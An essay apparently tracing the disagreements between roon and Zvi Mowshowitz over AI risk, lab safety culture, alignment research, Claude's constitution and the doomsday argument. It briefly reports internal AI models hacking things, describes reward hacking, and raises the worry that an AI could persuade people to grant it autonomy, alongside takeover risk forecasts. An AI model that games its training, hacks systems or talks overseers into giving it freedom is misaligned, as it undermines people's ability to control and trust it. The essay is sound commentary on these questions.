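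Mowshowitz reprinted the argument in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* and agreed that the two labs had unusually strong safety cultures, but he thought their people were still nowhere near paranoid enough. He wrote this in early August, before he learned that OpenAI's staff had seen the messages and carried on.

Drake Thomas, who works at Anthropic, gave roon a more practical answer. He said that safety researchers have more new problems than they can handle and that many precautions are costly. He expected far fewer incidents if they could spend ten years implementing their existing ideas with little regard for cost. This matters for responsibility because somebody at each lab decides how much time and money to spend on precautions. roon is surely right that careful people make mistakes, but a lab that knows this has to decide whether to run a test in which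 one mistake could be serious.

In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz said he "would not be okay working on resuming capabilities development" at OpenAI unless the company offered much stronger assurances than it had given in public. But he was glad that OpenAI was deliberately slowing down, and he mostly had no objection to its releasing systems it had already built. He urged capabilities researchers to switch to alignment work that would still hold up once AI was doing AI research, but he didn't tell everyone to quit.

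Yo Shavit of the OpenAI Foundation estimated that only about 20 of OpenAI's more than 1,000 researchers were doing such work. He said it would take a mass of researchers pushing "with their voices and feet" to change that. He thought lack of expertise was no excuse, because any good researcher at a top lab could, for example, build better monitors. Mo Bavarian, a longtime capabilities researcher at OpenAI, had once thought alignment work premature, but by then he was calling it the most critical thing facing the field.

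Mowshowitz probably demanded strong assurances because he had little faith in OpenAI's promises. In *OpenAI #16*, he discussed an old pact under which Altman would resign if two colleagues both asked him to. The men agreed that the pact had existed, although Altman disputed how others described it. Mowshowitz remarked that everyone knew by then what such an informal agreement was worth. He also criticized OpenAI's written terms for military work, writing in *Secretary of War Tweets That Anthropic is Now a Supply Chain Risk* that they offered almost no protections.

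Many safety researchers had already left OpenAI, including those who founded Anthropic. Altman said this was because his "vibes" didn't fit with much of traditional AI safety, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation*. More people resigned from leading labs in early 2026, and Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #155* that none of their parting statements were especially reassuring.

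roon stayed. He doesn't seem to have explained publicly, in 2025 or 2026, why he did so or what he thinks OpenAI owes everyone else. His magic-button post and his signature on the Pacing the Frontier letter show what he wanted the world to do, but they leave open what one employee should do in the meantime. Under his own rule from 2024, he could keep working while others tried to arrange a slowdown. Mowshowitz's rule would have him ask again whether the work is worth doing. For all anyone outside can tell, roon has asked himself that and decided to stay.

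## How serious the danger is, and what alignment work means

Whether roon was right to stay at OpenAI depends largely on how dangerous the work is. In 2024 he and his critics conflated three questions about the danger: how likely disaster is, how much an ordinary person can know about it, and how anxious anyone should be. An answer to one doesn't settle the others, since a person can put the chance of catastrophe at 40% and still sleep well.

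### How likely disaster is

"I'm generally optimistic about AI technology," roon told Leahy in the exchange preserved in *Read the Roon*. He didn't give a probability of disaster or say how large a risk an optimist could accept. He was optimistic even though he expected a lot of AI and more or less took a singularity for granted. In his interview later that year, the host of The Cognitive Revolution pointed out that roon thought AI might well match Terence Tao at mathematics or outperform Elon Musk at running companies within the decade.

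roon is therefore an awkward case for something Mowshowitz wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* in August 2026. Mowshowitz said that sincere disagreements about AI policy usually come down to how fast people expect AI to progress and what they expect it to be able to do. In 2024 both men took very powerful AI seriously, yet they disagreed about what to do. They probably differed more over how hard such AI would be to control, and over whether anyone could change its course.

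roon's optimism had limits. He said he was not e/acc and was "repelled by the idea of letting the strongest replicator win." A replicator is anything that makes copies of itself, and the strongest is the one whose copies crowd out everything else, whether or not anybody would value the result. Mowshowitz didn't comment on this remark in 2024, but he has the same reaction. In August 2026 he quoted the Stanford economist Philip Trammell, who warned of self-replicating machines that burn up the universe's energy in order to spread. Another economist, Robin Hanson, observed that many people really don't like worlds of Darwinian selection. "I am one of those people," Mowshowitz wrote.

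Disliking that future doesn't prevent it. If AI companies compete to build the most capable systems, the systems that win customers and contracts will spread, and those may not be the ones people would choose on reflection. roon needed to give a reason to expect a better result from this competition, and in 2024 he didn't.

Drake Thomas of Anthropic, who signed the Pacing the Frontier letter, gave around a 40% chance to an outcome about as bad as human extinction, or worse. He gave another 30% to a future that has some good in it but falls far short of what a wiser civilization could have achieved. He called these numbers very approximate and said they change from day to day. Dean Ball thought things would probably go extraordinarily well with even moderate prudence.

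Mowshowitz attributes Ball's optimism to a different picture of superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans at nearly everything). Mowshowitz's own most pessimistic statement was conditional on a prediction by the policy analyst Samuel Hammond that once AI fully automates AI research, each day could bring advances that used to take three to six months. If that happens, Mowshowitz wrote, "humanity is probably toast."

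### What people can know, and how they should feel

In 2024, roon said most people have no insight into whether AGI will cause ruin. He compared this with not knowing whether a gamma-ray burst will end mankind, or whether electing the wrong candidate will doom the earth to global warming. Nobody can stop a gamma-ray burst, a flash of radiation from deep space, so advance warning would hardly help. Few voters can model the climate, but they can learn what climate scientists have concluded and vote accordingly. AGI is more like the climate case, although AGI experts disagree much more than climate scientists do.

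Ignorance isn't a reason for optimism, either. A passenger who can't tell whether a plane is safe still wants somebody competent to inspect it.

Mowshowitz didn't dispute that most people lack insight, but in November 2026 he advised his readers on how to use the forecasts of people who study the subject. The evaluator METR had reported that AI was speeding up AI research, and many forecasters had moved their predictions earlier. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, saw a "material risk of AI takeover in the next 6-12 months". In *AI #194* (2026), Mowshowitz agreed that there was a "real and substantial risk" of passing the point of no return in 2027, but he thought people had changed their minds too much.

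Mowshowitz told readers to prepare for the world to go crazy in 2027, but also for the possibility that things would still look mostly normal in 2029. If 2027 is quiet, he thought, the people who gave warnings should lose some credibility, but not much. He compared them to the forecaster Nate Silver, who gave Donald Trump a real chance in 2016 when others were 99% sure Hillary Clinton would win. A Clinton victory would have counted only slightly against Silver.

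Roon thought that even alignment researchers do best when they play with a problem and interrogate it, instead of letting neuroticism drive them. Mowshowitz largely agreed, and wanted people to worry only as much as they need to find and take the most useful actions. Leahy also granted that many people who react badly to the danger would do better not to react at all.

roon is on his firmest ground here, but the advice has no bearing on how big the danger is. roon himself saw a difficulty with staying playful, writing that nobody can wield agency well without having fun, and that real power demands a level of care that makes fun hard. "It works until it doesn't," he concluded.

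### The "capabilities vs alignment" framing

In another post in *Read the Roon*, roon warns that once people accept "the capabilities vs alignment framing", it is all over and they become "mind killed". Capabilities work makes AI systems able to do more. "Mind killed" is slang for no longer weighing arguments because one has taken a side. roon didn't elaborate, but he probably meant that people who sort research into two camps start judging projects by their label instead of their effects.

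Mowshowitz asked what a better framing would be. He accepted that nearly all alignment work is likely to be capabilities work too, and that much capabilities work can help with alignment. But he wanted people to ask whether each project advances control faster than capability.

The method that turned language models into chatbots, called reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a good example of the overlap. It works in three steps:

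1. People compare pairs of answers from a model and choose the better one.
2. Developers train a second model to predict those choices.
3. They then train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly.

A model trained this way follows instructions more reliably, which makes it better aligned. It is also far more useful. In 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger.

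As roon suggests, it is pointless to argue over which camp the method belongs to, but we can still use Mowshowitz's question to distinguish between two projects that build on it. Suppose one team collects more comparisons to make the chatbot's answers more pleasing to customers, while another builds tools that help the human judges notice when a persuasive answer is false. Both teams improve the product, but the second also helps people check work they couldn't otherwise evaluate, so it probably does more for control. That estimate could be wrong if the tools mainly let the company release a much more powerful model sooner.

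Mowshowitz sees a similar overlap in Claude, Anthropic's AI model. Anthropic trains it on a constitution, a long document describing the character and values the company wants it to have. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Mowshowitz wrote that making Claude genuinely good also seems to produce better results for users, and helps the company recruit. "We may have gotten extraordinarily lucky here," he added. If that overlap ends, a lab will have to choose between a better-behaved model and a more profitable one, as in the framing that roon dislikes.

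By August 2026, Mowshowitz was more concerned with the difference between quick fixes and lasting solutions in alignment work. Yo Shavit's example was reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in its training task instead of doing what the task was meant to teach. A lab can assemble data to correct the latest model's most common trick. Shavit said this helps a company ship a product within a month, but it keeps models "temporarily roughly usable" while the unaddressed problems grow.

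He suggested a more ambitious experiment, in which researchers would remove every opportunity to cheat from older training tasks, train a model on what was left, and see whether it still cheated. Mowshowitz strongly endorsed Shavit's statement. He thought narrow fixes could even disguise the underlying problem, although they are worthwhile if they produce models that can help solve it. Two projects can therefore both count as alignment and differ enormously in value, which supports roon's suspicion of labels.

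### Rules, character and actual models

roon and Mowshowitz agreed about something more specific in February 2026. Isaac Asimov's science fiction stories feature robots that must obey a few fixed laws, the first of which forbids them to harm humans. roon took Asimov to be suggesting that a legal structure can't align AI on its own. Mowshowitz called him "spot on". He said the stories are mostly about how Asimov's strategies break down, and that the strategies are ultimately bad for humanity even when they succeed.

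OpenAI relies more on rules than Anthropic does. Windows on Theory's *Thoughts on Claude's Constitution* (2026), a personal essay by a member of OpenAI's alignment team, describes the company's Model Spec as a collection of principles and rules, each with a specific authority. Claude's constitution is meant more as an account of what "constitutes" Claude. Mowshowitz thought Anthropic's emphasis on character was right for current models. He called OpenAI's emphasis on rules second best and "more doomed", though far better than having no such document.

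roon's remark doesn't commit him to that ranking. He could think that rules are inadequate alone and still want them alongside good training and monitoring. But he had accepted part of Mowshowitz's case against relying on them.

Mowshowitz doesn't think character is enough. What an AI is told to do will sometimes conflict with what is right. He describes Anthropic's answer as keeping the company in charge but letting Claude refuse on ethical grounds. Anthropic's plan to give Claude more autonomy as trust increases made him "extremely nervous". He expected that by the time it mattered, an AI that didn't deserve autonomy would be able to convince people that it did.

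Mowshowitz called Claude's constitution the best approach anyone knows about, but expected that it alone would fail if Claude became sufficiently advanced. He took a similar view of Anthropic in October 2026, writing in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that a lab can be the best of the alternatives and still be "insufficient to meet the moment".

roon has commented on Anthropic's relationship with its model too. In a post that Hotes (2026) copied in *What is Anthropic?*, he wrote that Anthropic "loves and worships claude" and that Claude runs a significant part of it. He said the same was partly true of OpenAI. Mowshowitz wasn't answering roon when he worried about AIs talking their way into autonomy. Still, if roon's description is accurate, the worry is more serious, because people who love a model and depend on it should be easier for it to persuade.

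roon was harsher about one of OpenAI's own models, GPT-4o, to which some users had become deeply attached. OpenAI tried to withdraw it in August 2025 and met with protests. "The long tail of GPT-4o interactions scares me," roon wrote in a post reproduced in Kellogg's *Bluesky Thread* (2025). He meant the unusual conversations that make up a small share of the total, and he said he hadn't appreciated the scale on which strange things were happening. According to #keep4o, a campaign to restore the model, he said that November that it was insufficiently aligned and that he hoped it would die soon.

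In 2024, roon said that every time a deployment had worried him, he had been wrong to worry. But GPT-4o came to frighten him more than a year after its release. His fear shows that he no longer thought his company's releases had all turned out well. It doesn't show that he had become afraid of human extinction, since a chatbot can harm its users without threatening everyone else.

### The singularity and the anthropic argument

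By August 2026, roon's optimism had become more qualified. He wrote that he was sympathetic to "anthropic principle arguments" about the singularity. He said the planet goes through a machine intelligence singularity only once, so living through it is pretty weird and "bodes poorly in some ways." In the same exchange, roon accepted the label of religious fanatic, and Mowshowitz shared his foreboding but advised people to carry on as usual.

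Anthropic arguments (unrelated to the company) concern what people can infer from existing at a particular time and place. The best known is the doomsday argument, which the physicist Brandon Carter devised in the 1980s.

Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live, and that both totals seem equally likely at first. Roughly 100 billion people have been born so far, so everyone alive today is among roughly the first 100 billion. That group makes up half of all humans if the total is 200 billion, but only one in 2,000 if it is 200 trillion. Being in the group is therefore 1,000 times as likely under the smaller total, which raises the probability of that total from 50% to about 99.9%. Even someone who had given it only a 1% chance would end up at about 91%.

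roon's version replaces birth order with living through the singularity, but the arithmetic is the same. About eight billion people are alive now, which is 4% of 200 billion and 0.004% of 200 trillion.

The calculation assumes that people should reason as if they were random draws from all the humans who will ever live, which philosophers call the self-sampling assumption. The main objection is that a larger population also gives any particular person more chances to exist. With 200 trillion people there are 1,000 times as many chances, and counting this as evidence exactly cancels the 1,000 to 1 ratio. But the same reasoning oddly favors any theory that predicts more people, however little other evidence there is for it. Philosophers still disagree about which way to reason.

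Even if the argument works, it doesn't show that AI is the threat. The total number of humans could be small because of a war or low birth rates, or because humanity's descendants no longer count as human. The argument also doesn't help people decide which precautions to take. A safety test that was worth running before the calculation is still worth running after it. This may be why Mowshowitz told people to carry on as they otherwise would.

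Mowshowitz and roon disagree less than they did in 2024. roon now says openly that the situation looks bad in some ways, and he has signed a letter asking for the means to slow down. They may now disagree most about alignment research. Mowshowitz endorsed roon's hopeful July post about what researchers could do with six more months, but he expects that even the best current method, used alone, would fail for much more advanced AI.
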